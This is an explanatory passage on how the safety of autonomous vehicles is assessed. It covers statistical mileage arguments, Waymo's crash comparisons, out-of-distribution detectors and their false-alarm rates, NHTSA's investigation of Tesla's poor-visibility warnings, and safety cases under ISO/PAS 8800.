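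The method also covers a move to a new city. Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles without a death in the first city, and the assessor is 99% confident that the death rate in the second will be no higher. The car then needs about 19 million miles in the second city to support the same claim there. If the assessor is only 80% confident, it needs around 170 million. This is more than the first city required, because the assessor had strong grounds for expecting the car to meet its target there but has only the weaker comparison between cities for the second.

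Few people would say that a car from Phoenix is probably just as safe on ice in a Finnish winter. If the assessor's confidence in that comparison is no greater than the original doubt about the target (10% in this example), the guaranteed confidence in the claim is zero, however far the car has driven in either place. The assessor would then need separate evidence about winter driving as a starting point.

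### One failure rate or several?

Peter Popov, who works at the London university centre that developed much of this method, objects to using a single failure rate for all roads. In his view, the method finds the most cautious prior within a model that is already wrong. In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (2025), he proposes giving each operating condition its own accident rate and weighting it by the share of miles driven in that condition.

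The share of driving in each condition and the accident rate in that condition are both uncertain, and the miles driven update the estimates of both. A mile on a wet motorway changes the estimated accident rate on wet motorways and makes them look a little more common, but it doesn't change the estimated accident rate on snow.

Popov illustrates the difference with five imaginary cars that each drive 100 miles without an accident. He deliberately sets their accident rates far higher than real ones. The overall rates in the last row follow from his figures.

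| Condition | Share of miles, before → after | Accidents per 1,000 miles, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the most dangerous) | 10% → 23% | 6.6 → 4.7 |
| 2 | 10% → 22% | 2.5 → 2.2 |
| 3 | 40% → 25% | 1.3 → 1.2 |
| 4 | 30% → 18% | 2.0 → 1.9 |
| 5 | 10% → 13% | 2.5 → 2.1 |
| Overall | | 2.29 → 2.45 |

The estimated accident rate falls in every condition, as it should after 500 miles without an accident, but the overall rate rises because the cars drove in the most dangerous condition more often than expected. If each condition had kept its original share, the overall rate would have fallen to 1.95 per 1,000 miles. Before the drives, the assessor was 82% confident that the overall rate was below 3 per 1,000 miles. Conservative Bayesian inference raises this confidence to 93%, while Popov's model lowers it to 76%.

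Accidents have the opposite effect. After two accidents in the 500 miles, conservative Bayesian inference gives a confidence of about one in a million that the rate is below 1 per 1,000 miles, while Popov's model gives 2%. The worst prior is now one in which a car that meets its target is almost perfect, so even one accident makes it very unlikely that this is such a car. In the keynote talk *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026) called the method too "brittle" for practical use.

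His own model has weaknesses too. It uses the mix of roads in the test as evidence of the mix in later use. If engineers deliberately sent the cars into the most dangerous condition, the rise from 10% to 23% is no evidence of where customers will drive. An assessor could avoid this problem by taking the share of each condition from traffic and weather records.

The model also assumes that success in one condition is no evidence of safety in another, although a single fault can cause accidents in both rain and snow. Popov acknowledges that this is a strong assumption and points out that a single-rate model makes the opposite one, since it counts each mile as if the car had driven it in every condition at once. The right assumption must lie between these two, but nobody knows how much a mile in rain should count as evidence of safety in snow.

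For a move to a new place, Popov's approach still seems much better than the other. The developer changes each condition's share, sees which conditions now matter most, and tests those. But the conditions can't be too narrow. If 100 million failure-free miles are divided evenly among 1,000 conditions, each has only 100,000 miles and a limit of 3 × 10⁻⁵.

The developer must also have recorded the conditions in enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that either accepts the car's plan or intervenes. In one example, it makes two needless interventions and misses two dangers in 50,000 decisions. A log that records only "four failures" would not distinguish between them. They found that assessors who try to fill such gaps cautiously can still end up dangerously optimistic.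 Better records take work because, when the car brakes and the outcome is safe, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to tell whether it had to brake.

### What can a new software version inherit?

An update can change the set of inputs on which the software fails. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore argues that test miles support a reliability claim only for the version of the software that drove them. Zhao and colleagues treat a new version the same way as a new city. If the old version has driven 69 million clean miles and there is 99% confidence that the new one is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million more.

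Even Waymo's fleet, which drives roughly half a million miles a day, would struggle to meet the strict rule for deaths. If the company released new software every six weeks (a hypothetical interval), each version would drive about 21 million miles. Even with no deaths in those miles, the upper limit on the version's death rate would be 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ per mile, or 13 times the human rate.

But some evidence from earlier versions still counts. Evidence about the brakes holds if nobody changed them, and so does the verification of a separate, unchanged safety layer. Regression tests on recorded scenes also count. A developer's record of past updates can help set the confidence that a new version is no worse. If one in fifty updates made the driving more dangerous, that confidence should start at about 98%. The software update that made some Waymo cars drive past stopped school buses would count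 as one that made the driving more dangerous.

Developers can also release an update to a few cars at first. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Bishop and colleagues on this approach, in which clean miles at each stage support a claim about a limited number of future miles. A simple version shows why the stages help. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, then

chance of no failure in the next m miles = n / (n + m)

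After a million clean miles, a system has a 91% chance of driving the next 100,000 without a failure, but only a 9% chance of driving the next ten million without one. A small next step therefore needs much less evidence than a full release. These estimates hold only if the next miles resemble the last ones, so clean miles on a software update in Phoenix in June are weak evidence of how it will perform in Denver in January.

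### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Injury crashes are common enough to measure directly. Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires, regardless of who was at fault. It compares them with police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways.

Waymo adjusts the human crash rate upward in two ways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which are often dense and have more crashes. It also assumes that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, which multiplies the human rate by about 1.47. Without this second adjustment, Waymo's injury crash rate would be about 74% below the human rate, instead of 82%.

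| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's rate varies much less between cities than the human rate. San Francisco shows the largest reduction mainly because its human benchmark is high, so the percentages depend a good deal on how well Waymo constructed the benchmark.

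Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, or about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. The results for single cities are less certain. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in Atlanta because its cars had no such crash in 8.6 million miles there. The 3/n upper limit for that distance is 0.35 crashes per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. Human drivers would be expected to have about two such crashes over the same distance, with about a 15% chance of having none.

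The reduction also differs by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less common than for human drivers, and single-vehicle injury crashes were 97% less common, with 2 instead of 72. Rear-end crashes fell by only 48%, which isn't surprising, because a car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind.

### Independent checks and criticism

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher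 than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

IIHS's figure for San Francisco, 35%, is far below Waymo's 90%, but the two measure different things. IIHS counted crashes with or without injuries through the end of 2024, while Waymo's figure covers only injuries and runs to June 2026. Waymo's weighting towards busy districts may also explain part of the gap. IIHS had to judge from written reports whether an ordinary driver would have called the police, and its result rests on 64 driverless crashes, so it has a wide margin of error.

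IIHS mainly criticized the federal reporting system, which requires companies to report crashes but not miles. Of the companies in the study, only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the other companies' cars crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) partly avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage, but the mix cannot show whether crashes became more or less frequent overall.

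Another objection is that ordinary drivers include people who are drunk or tired, or whose cars lack modern safety features. Insurance data address the part about cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* reports that a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for people in recent cars. Waymo has no comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

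Waymo also combines the results from all its software versions, because smaller groups of miles give less certain results. This is a good reason when counting serious injuries, but a weak one when counting all injury crashes. In 21 million miles, the fleet would have about 14 injury crashes at its present rate, and human drivers would have about 79. Waymo could therefore show whether its latest software does at least as well as the average across all versions.

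Even so, the record is strong evidence about the conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. Chance cannot explain a difference that large. Even if the human benchmark were twice as high as it should be, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than the corrected benchmark. Empty cars probably account for a little of the difference, because they have no passengers to injure, but the rate of crashes that set off an airbag was also 82% lower. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) supports the same conclusion, using much the same method on the first 56.7 million miles, and the insurance claims and the IIHS study support it using different methods.

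### New cities and snow

Waymo's rates in the five cities fall in a narrow range, from 0.52 to 0.86 injury crashes per million miles. Each city was once new to the company, so a sixth with similar roads and weather would probably have a similar rate if Waymo prepared for it as carefully. But Waymo chose these five cities and decided when each was ready, so they are not a random sample.

The record contains almost no evidence about driving in snow. Waymo states that the cities in its comparison have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its own data nor the human benchmark includes snow. Its cars had almost no single-vehicle crashes, but they drove on roads where tyres nearly always grip. Ice makes one such crash, sliding off the road, more likely. The comparison also leaves out the freeways where the cars entered construction zones, and its injury count excludes cars that drive into floods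 without hurting anyone.

A few million miles, rather than hundreds of millions, could be enough to learn something useful about snow. Suppose people had 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on snow and a driverless car had 0.67, the same as the present averages. In three million miles on snow, the car would have about two injury crashes. The 95% upper limit after two crashes is 6.3 divided by the miles driven, or 2.1 per million miles, which is clearly below the human rate. Three hundred cars could drive that far in 100 snowy days at 100 miles a day each. The same test would probably also show if the car were worse than people on snow.

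The data on human drivers needed for the comparison may be harder to obtain. Waymo says its benchmark relies on annual averages of how far people drive, which cannot be split by time of day. They cannot be split by weather either. A Finnish comparison would need an estimate of how many miles people drive on snow and ice, and a count of their crashes in those conditions.

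## Can a vehicle tell that it has left the conditions it was trained for?

A driverless car that hasn't driven enough miles on snow to establish its safety there could still be safe in a snowy city if it detected the snow in time and slowed down or stopped. A driver-assistance system could detect the snow and warn its driver. Both need a way to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which are sensor readings or situations unlike those in the training data. Existing detectors catch some of these inputs, but they also raise false alarms on ordinary roads and can miss kinds of input their developers did not expect.

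It isn't obvious what a detector should look for, because researchers have no agreed definition of out-of-distribution data, as Sinha and colleagues point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*. A University of York review, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), illustrates the difficulty with a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operational design domain (ODD). A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the network may not have learned it from the few training images that show it. The network may also fail to learn a sign because of how its developers set up the training. A check on the car's location and the weather would at best catch only the Chinese sign.

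### Why a network's own confidence is a poor warning

The simplest detector raises an alarm whenever the network's highest probability for any answer falls below a threshold. This catches some mistakes, because that probability tends to be lower when the network is wrong. But it can also be very high for inputs unlike any in the training data.

Suppose a network must label each object as a car, a cyclist or a pedestrian, and a reindeer walks onto the road. The network computes a score for each label and turns the scores into probabilities:

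probability of a label = e^(its score) / (the sum of e^(score) over all labels)

If the network gives the reindeer a score of 6 for cyclist, 2 for pedestrian and 1 for car, the probability of a cyclist is 403/414, or about 98%. The three probabilities must add up to 100%, so the formula can't assign any probability to "none of these". Developers can add a fourth label for everything else, but the network has to learn that label from examples too, and those examples may not include reindeer.

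A network's confidence can even increase as inputs get further from its training data. For example, a network might use a single feature, x, to tell pedestrians from bushes. If the training pedestrians all have x near 1 and the bushes have x near −1, the network might learn the score 4x. A pedestrian at x = 1 then gets a score of 4, or 98% confidence. An object at x = 5, far from every training example, gets a score of 20, or 99.9999998% confidence. Many real networks are made of pieces that are each linear like this one, so their scores can also keep growing as inputs move away from the data. The limited range of camera pixel values restricts this effect somewhat, but Sinha and colleagues cite research showing that networks often assign high probabilities to wrong answers on out-of-distribution inputs.

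### Disagreement among several networks

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task. Developers might train four networks on the same recordings, each starting from different random settings, and then compare their answers to every new image. Training pushes the networks towards the same answers on familiar images but not on unfamiliar ones, where their answers depend more on their random starting settings.

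The detector has to separate disagreement from ordinary doubt. Let q be a network's probability that an object is a pedestrian, and let H(q) be the entropy, which is high when q is near 50%. Then

disagreement = H(average of q) − average of H(q)

If all four networks give 50%, perhaps because the object is distant and blurred, both terms are 0.69 and the disagreement is zero. If two networks give 95% and the other two give 5%, the average is still 50%, but each network's own prediction is fairly confident. The disagreement is then 0.69 − 0.20, or 0.49, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer.

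Running four networks takes about four times as much computing as running one. A less demanding method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network several times and randomly switches off different parts each time. Neither method helps when every version makes the same mistake. Four networks trained only on bare roads may all take smooth grey ice for wet asphalt, in which case the detector will find no disagreement.

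Filos, Tigas and colleagues applied ensembles to planning in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020). They trained several models to rate how likely a human driver would be to take a given path. Their planner scored each path by its lowest rating from any model, then chose the path with the highest score. If three models rate one path 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and another 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, the first has the higher average, but the planner picks the second because no model gives it a very low rating.

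The experiment tested the planner in simulated scenes absent from its training, such as roundabouts and hills. The planner recognised and recovered from some of the shifts, and generally did better than planners that did not account for disagreement. In another version, the car asked a human driver for a demonstration when it was too uncertain, and learned from it. The models were small by today's standards, and a driverless taxi has no human on board to give a demonstration, but the experiment is still a useful early example because it tested recovery as well as detection.

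### Distance and reconstruction error

Another kind of detector measures how far a new image is from the training examples. Comparing pixels works badly, because moving the camera by a few centimetres changes almost all of them. Developers therefore usually compare the network's internal features, which are the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. A simple version works as follows:

1. Developers run the training images through the network and store the features, perhaps 500 numbers for each image.
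2. For each feature i, they calculate the average, mᵢ, and the typical spread around it, sᵢ.
3. When a new image arrives with features zᵢ, the software adds up (zᵢ − mᵢ)² / sᵢ² over all the features. The square root of this sum is the distance.
4. The software raises an alarm if the distance is greater than it was for 99% of the familiar images that developers held back from training.

Dividing by the spread matters because features vary by different amounts. A difference of 0.5 adds 25 to the sum if the feature's usual spread is 0.1, but only 0.06 if the spread is 2. More complex versions account for features that vary together, or measure the distance to the nearest stored examples.

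This method can fail because the network learned its features to tell its known labels apart and may have discarded whatever makes a new object unusual. If the features mostly record a narrow moving shape with thin parts near the ground, the reindeer's features may be close to those of the cyclists. Retraining the network or using test-time adaptation during a drive also changes the features, so developers then have to recalculate the averages and the threshold.

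A detector can use reconstruction error to flag unfamiliar images without needing labels. Developers train a network called an autoencoder to compress each training image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from them. The autoencoder learns to rely on patterns in the training images, so it should rebuild different kinds of images less accurately. The detector calculates the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones, and raises an alarm if it is too large.

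Averaging the reconstruction error over the whole image can hide a small but important object. Suppose the average is usually 0.0100, and a pedestrian in an unfamiliar coat covers 0.1% of the image with an error of 0.5. The average rises only to 0.0105. Thick fog could lower the error, because a smooth grey image is easy to reconstruct.

Developers can also train a detector on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Hodge and colleagues say that such detectors tend to do better than those trained without labels, but the developer has to collect or generate the unfamiliar examples. A detector trained on artificial fog may learn to recognise only artificial fog. Incorrect labels also clearly reduced performance in a test of 20 detection algorithms by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, described in the York review. Many of the algorithms could not separate unfamiliar images from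 familiar ones that the network had misclassified.

That last problem may matter less on the road than in a benchmark, since a car needs a warning in both cases. It matters more when engineers use the alarms to decide what driving to record next, because extra examples may not fix a mistake on a familiar image.

### Conformal prediction

The detectors described so far produce a number, and somebody has to decide how large it must be before the car reacts. Conformal prediction is a way to choose the limit so that errors occur no more often than a stated rate. For example, a developer who wants an error margin for the estimated distance to a pedestrian can proceed as follows:

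1. Take 999 labelled cases that the network did not train on, and calculate the error in each distance estimate.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and pick the 950th. Suppose it is 2 m.
3. Add this margin to every new estimate, so that an estimate of 20 m becomes a range of 18 to 22 m.

The true distance will then fall inside the range at least 95% of the time, however bad the network is. The guarantee requires the 999 old cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that the 1,000 cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the probability that it is among the 950 smallest is 950/1,000, or 95%.

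Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If the old cases came from clear roads and the new one comes from a snowstorm, the new error is more likely to be near the top of the ranking. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and snow doubles their typical size. The car will still report a margin of 2 m, but the range will now contain the true distance only about 67% of the time.

The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. If only 0.1% of the cases involve snow, the range could be wrong every time it snows and still be right 95% of the time overall.

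Developers can use the same idea to detect unfamiliar images. The detector compares each new image's distance from the training data with the distances of 999 familiar images, and raises an alarm if it is among the ten largest of the 1,000. A familiar image will then cause a false alarm at most 1% of the time. An unusually high rank is a sign that the new image breaks the assumption that it came from the same conditions as the familiar ones. But the method doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar images it will catch, because that depends on whether conditions such as snow increase the distance.

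Several slightly unusual images in a row can be stronger evidence of unfamiliar conditions than one. Hodge and colleagues describe a method by Kaur and colleagues that combines results from a sliding window of time using a formula by the statistician Ronald Fisher. If three independent images are each among the most unusual 5%, the formula gives a probability of about 0.6% that familiar conditions would produce results this extreme. But consecutive camera images show nearly the same street, so they aren't independent. If a poster on a bus shelter looks odd in the first image, it will probably look odd in the next two, so those images add much less evidence than the formula assumes unless the calculation corrects for this.

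### About 105 false alarms for each true one

A detector that does well in tests can still be of little use on the road if unfamiliar moments are rare. Suppose one moment in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of these but also raises a false alarm in 1% of familiar moments. In a million moments, it would catch 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raise 9,999 false alarms in the other 999,900, so less than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

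If each moment lasts a second, the car gets 36 false alarms an hour and meets something unfamiliar about once every three hours.

Making the detector catch every unfamiliar moment would barely help, because it would still raise 100 false alarms for each true one. Developers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the detector then misses more unfamiliar moments. The table shows the effect of a higher threshold, assuming the detector's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for familiar moments and one for unfamiliar ones.

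| Unfamiliar moments | False-alarm rate | True alarms per million moments | Missed | False alarms | False alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 105 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 81 | 19 | 1,000 | 12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 60 | 40 | 100 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 95,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 0.09 |

The last row shows the same detector in a place where a tenth of all moments are unfamiliar, and there it produces about ten true alarms for each false one. A detector that seems useless in California could therefore be valuable in a Finnish winter, if it really catches 95% of the unfamiliar winter moments. A sharp rise in alarms across a fleet also suggests that conditions have changed, even if most of the alarms are false.

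Waiting for several alarms in a row filters out some of the isolated false ones, but it delays the car's response. At 80 km/h, a car that waits for three alarms a second apart travels 44 m between the first and the third. Waiting also doesn't help if a strange shadow causes a false alarm for as long as it is in view.

Hodge and colleagues advise developers to write the required rates into the specification, such as a false-alarm rate of no more than X% while catching Y% of unfamiliar inputs, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". They recommend doing this at the start of a project because an alarm affects the design of the whole vehicle. Something has to receive the alarm, decide how serious it is and have a safe action ready. They add that monitoring on the road supports the safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, because it can show when that argument's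 assumptions no longer hold.

The calculation also shows why a separate detector, which the York review calls a wrapper, can be worth the extra computing. A detector built into the driving network takes less computing, but its performance depends on that network. A separate detector can use a radar or another camera, so it has a better chance of detecting when the network has lost its view, though it still has to meet the same false-alarm target.

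### When an unfamiliar input is dangerous

Many unfamiliar inputs don't affect safety, while some inputs that look ordinary are dangerous. For example, a car can safely ignore a new advertisement on a building, even though it may look nothing like the training data, but a small patch of ordinary-looking glare can hide a child.

Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers should consider how an input affects the whole robot's decisions, as well as how unusual it is and how much it lowers one network's accuracy. The same mistake can be harmless or disastrous depending on what the robot is doing. Benchmarks often don't measure this. In one common kind of test, researchers train a network to recognise land birds and then show it waterbirds. The shift is clear, but the result is little help in predicting whether a delivery drone would crash.

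A developer could put this into practice in a car by having the software compare plans. Suppose some of the networks classify a shape 60 m ahead as a plastic bag and others classify it as a crouching child. The software makes one plan for each possibility. If the shape is behind a crash barrier, both plans are the same and no alarm is needed. If it is in the lane, one plan continues at 80 km/h and the other brakes, so the car should slow down at once. Comparing plans would remove many of the 105 false alarms, because most odd-looking things beside a road don't change the plan.

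The method works only if the software includes the right possibilities. If every network fails to detect the child, the software will produce only one plan. An end-to-end system may also lack a separate list of objects from which to make the second plan, though developers can still test whether small changes to the image change the path.

Ice is especially hard to detect because it may not look unusual. In its discussion of reinforcement learning, the York review distinguishes changes in what a system observes from changes in how the world responds to its actions, and gives tyre grip as an example of the second. The software can detect a change in grip by comparing the car's movement with the movement it predicted, but only once the car has braked. Grip and visibility estimators like those in the ROADVIEW trials are meant to provide an earlier warning.

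Sinha and colleagues don't expect engineers to identify everything in the environment that affects a learned component, so they think safety is virtually impossible to prove without restrictive assumptions. They therefore want monitoring during operation that uses all of the robot's sensors.

### Tesla's warnings in fog and glare

Tesla has been working on an easier version of the problem, which is to detect conditions that engineers already know can blind a camera, such as glare, fog and dust. Engineers can collect examples of these conditions and train software to recognise them. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect poor visibility and warn the driver.

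On 18 March 2026 NHTSA opened an engineering analysis (EA26002) of these warnings, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The opening document is NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). FSD stands for Full Self-Driving, Tesla's name for the system in the United States. According to Electrek (2026), an engineering analysis is the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall.

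NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD began in October 2024 with four crashes and now covers nine. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that in the fatal one, in November 2023, a 2021 Model Y hit a pedestrian. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. The agency found more crashes in similar conditions in Tesla's responses, and in each one the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA is also looking at six more recent incidents that may be related.

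Tesla started work on an improved version of the software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. That doesn't mean it would have prevented them, and Tesla presumably expected no effect on the other six. NHTSA is concerned about both versions of the software. In March it did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

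Nine crashes don't give a failure rate, because the count leaves out every case in which the software warned a driver in time. The count may also leave out some crashes, since Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling kept it from identifying them consistently.

On 2 July, NHTSA used its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) to ask for the missing figures. The agency requested the numbers of correct warnings, false warnings and missed cases, the thresholds Tesla used, and the number of training examples that showed fog, glare or dust. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and how long it then takes to alert the driver. Anyone repeating the false-alarm calculation for a real car would need these figures.

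Several of NHTSA's questions concern the trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA asked why. It also asked what Tesla had changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had made the system miss more real hazards.

Tesla had good reason to want less false braking. In 2022 NHTSA opened a separate investigation of phantom braking after drivers complained that their cars suddenly lost 10 to 20 mph on highways. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* reports that such incidents fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025, and to three in 2026 before the case closed. Complaints had risen after Tesla dropped radar, though they also rose after a recall drew attention to the problem. No public figures show whether reducing false braking caused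 the cars to miss more hazards.

Some of what Tesla told NHTSA earlier in the investigation is secret. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (August 2025) states that Tesla requested confidentiality for one entire response, so no public version exists. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (March 2026) seeks confidentiality for marked parts of a submission on eight incidents.

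Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of performance that glare causes, according to NHTSA's summary of the first stage of the investigation. If this means using the camera's raw light readings, it could recover detail that ordinary image processing throws away, but not detail lost because fog scattered the light before it reached the lens. Tesla has also written on X that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions", and NHTSA has asked the company whether that is accurate.

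Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August. According to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those about the individual crashes, the design of the alerts and the attempts to reduce false braking. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the investigation as still under way.

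### What the car does after an alarm

An alarm improves safety only if the car's response does more good than harm. Suppose a response prevents an amount of harm L when the alarm is true, but causes an amount c every time the car uses it. If p is the probability that the alarm is true, the response is worthwhile when

p × L > c

In the example with 105 false alarms for each true one, p is about 0.94%, so the harm prevented has to be more than 106 times the harm caused. Easing off the accelerator could pass this test, but stopping in a motorway lane probably wouldn't. It therefore makes sense for the car to respond mildly to a weak alarm and more strongly as the evidence builds.

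Slowing down is the mildest response, and it gives the sensors more time to produce a clear view. The main danger is being hit from behind. If a car slows to 40 km/h in fog, a following driver who is still doing 100 km/h and can see 50 m has three seconds to react before hitting it. Slowing gently also takes a long distance, so the alarm has to come early. On ice, a car that loses 0.5 m/s of speed each second needs 370 m to go from 80 to 40 km/h.

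A driver-assistance system can hand control to the driver, but a late warning leaves very little time to react. Suppose the software takes one second to recognise fog, and the driver needs another 3.5 seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake. At 80 km/h the car travels 100 m before the brakes act, then needs another 84 m to stop on packed snow. Fog that obscures the camera's view also makes it harder for the driver to see what the car missed.

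Drivers also pay less attention when a system usually works well. The nine Tesla crashes suggested to NHTSA that the drivers may not have known that the system was impaired, or that they were responsible for stepping in. In a 2025 e-mail to Tesla, Tanya Topka, who directs the agency's Office of Defects Investigation, objected to a function that could encourage drowsy drivers to use the system. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with the system switched on, but Digital Trends notes that investigators have not confirmed that it was active. A warning to take over helps a sleeping driver only if it is loud and early enough to wake him. Frequent false warnings make the problem worse, because drivers learn to ignore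 warnings.

A driverless car can ask a remote operator for help. A person can often explain an odd scene at once, for example by recognising that a traffic light has lost power. But the operator sees the road through the car's sensors, so slush on the lens blocks the operator's view too, and video can't convey how slippery the road feels. The connection may be slow or fail. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a car at 80 km/h has moved 7 m by the time the operator sees the picture. Remote help is therefore better suited to a car that has already slowed down or stopped. Tesla's taxi service in California uses remote operators as backup for a driver in the car, according to Internet Info Agency (2026).

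If nobody can help, the car should reach a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state described earlier. On a quiet street this may cause only a short delay, but on a motorway the car may block a lane. The US Department of Transportation has urged developers to fix driverless vehicles that obstruct emergency services, saying that a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public", as reported in Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

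Finding a safe place to stop also depends on the car's perception, and a perception failure may be what set off the alarm. The car has to check that the shoulder is clear and that no cyclist is coming up beside it, using the same cameras and networks that are now in doubt. One solution is to keep an emergency stop planned at all times, so that a car that suddenly loses its view can follow the plan it made a moment earlier. That plan may well stay valid for the three seconds or so that a car needs to stop from 80 km/h on dry asphalt, but on ice the stop takes about 23 seconds, long enough for another vehicle to move into its path.

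## How can a system be approved when its limits are not fully known?

Developers cannot list every condition in which a learned driving system will fail, and the car's own detectors will miss some of them. These cars still reach public roads, either because an authority approves them or because the law lets a company release them without approval. Regulators increasingly ask the developer for a safety case, an argument that the system is safe, and rely less on a fixed set of driving tests. A good safety case also covers what the developer doesn't know and what will limit the harm if an unknown weakness appears.

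### The argument for one claim

"The vehicle is safe on snow-covered roads" is too vague to support or refute. The developer first has to state which snow, at what speed, and compared with what. A usable version might claim that on Finnish roads with packed snow, visibility of at least 100 m and a friction coefficient of at least 0.2, the car has no more injury crashes per kilometre than careful people driving on the same roads. This leaves out slush and ice, so the car must be able to recognise both. The rest of the argument could look like this:

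| Part | What the developer claims | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | The car drives itself only in the snow described | Tests of how often it overestimates grip or visibility |
| Data | The training recordings cover that snow | Counts by type of snow, light and road, from the same sensors as the car's |
| Test results | The car drives well enough there | Closed-loop and test-track results, and perhaps three million miles on snow |
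| Run-time monitors | The car notices worse conditions and responds in time | Rates of missed and false alarms on real winter roads |
| Remaining uncertainty | Situations the developer has not seen are rare enough | An estimate of how often new types of failure still appear in winter |
| After release | The developer will correct mistakes before they do much harm | Limits, set in advance, at which it will restrict or withdraw the fleet |

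The claim about snow depends on all of these parts. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the first five, their confidence that all five are true could be as low as 75%, because the five doubts of 5% could add up to 25%.

Several pieces of evidence can also share the same gap. If the test fleet never encountered frozen slush, the training data, the test results, the data used to set the monitor's alarm threshold, and the estimate of unseen failures will all omit it. A reviewer who counts these as four independent checks will be too confident. Evidence from another source, such as road-maintenance records or reports of human drivers' winter crashes, is more likely to reveal the gap.

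After release, the developer can check some of the argument's assumptions without waiting for a crash. If the argument depends on the car seriously overestimating grip no more than once in 1,000 km, but the fleet does so once in 200 km, the argument is already wrong.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, a specification that extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It covers the whole life of a system, including field data, retraining and regular re-evaluation of the safety argument, but it sets no failure rate that a car must achieve. According to its introduction, uses of AI differ too much and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The specification instead describes how to build a safety argument for each project.

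*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) uses the example of an imaginary network that recognises traffic signs on British roads. One requirement is to correctly detect stop signs in 95% of the video frames that have a stop sign within 80 m on the car's path. Hawkins derives this requirement from the number of missed signs per 1,000 miles that the developer considers acceptable.

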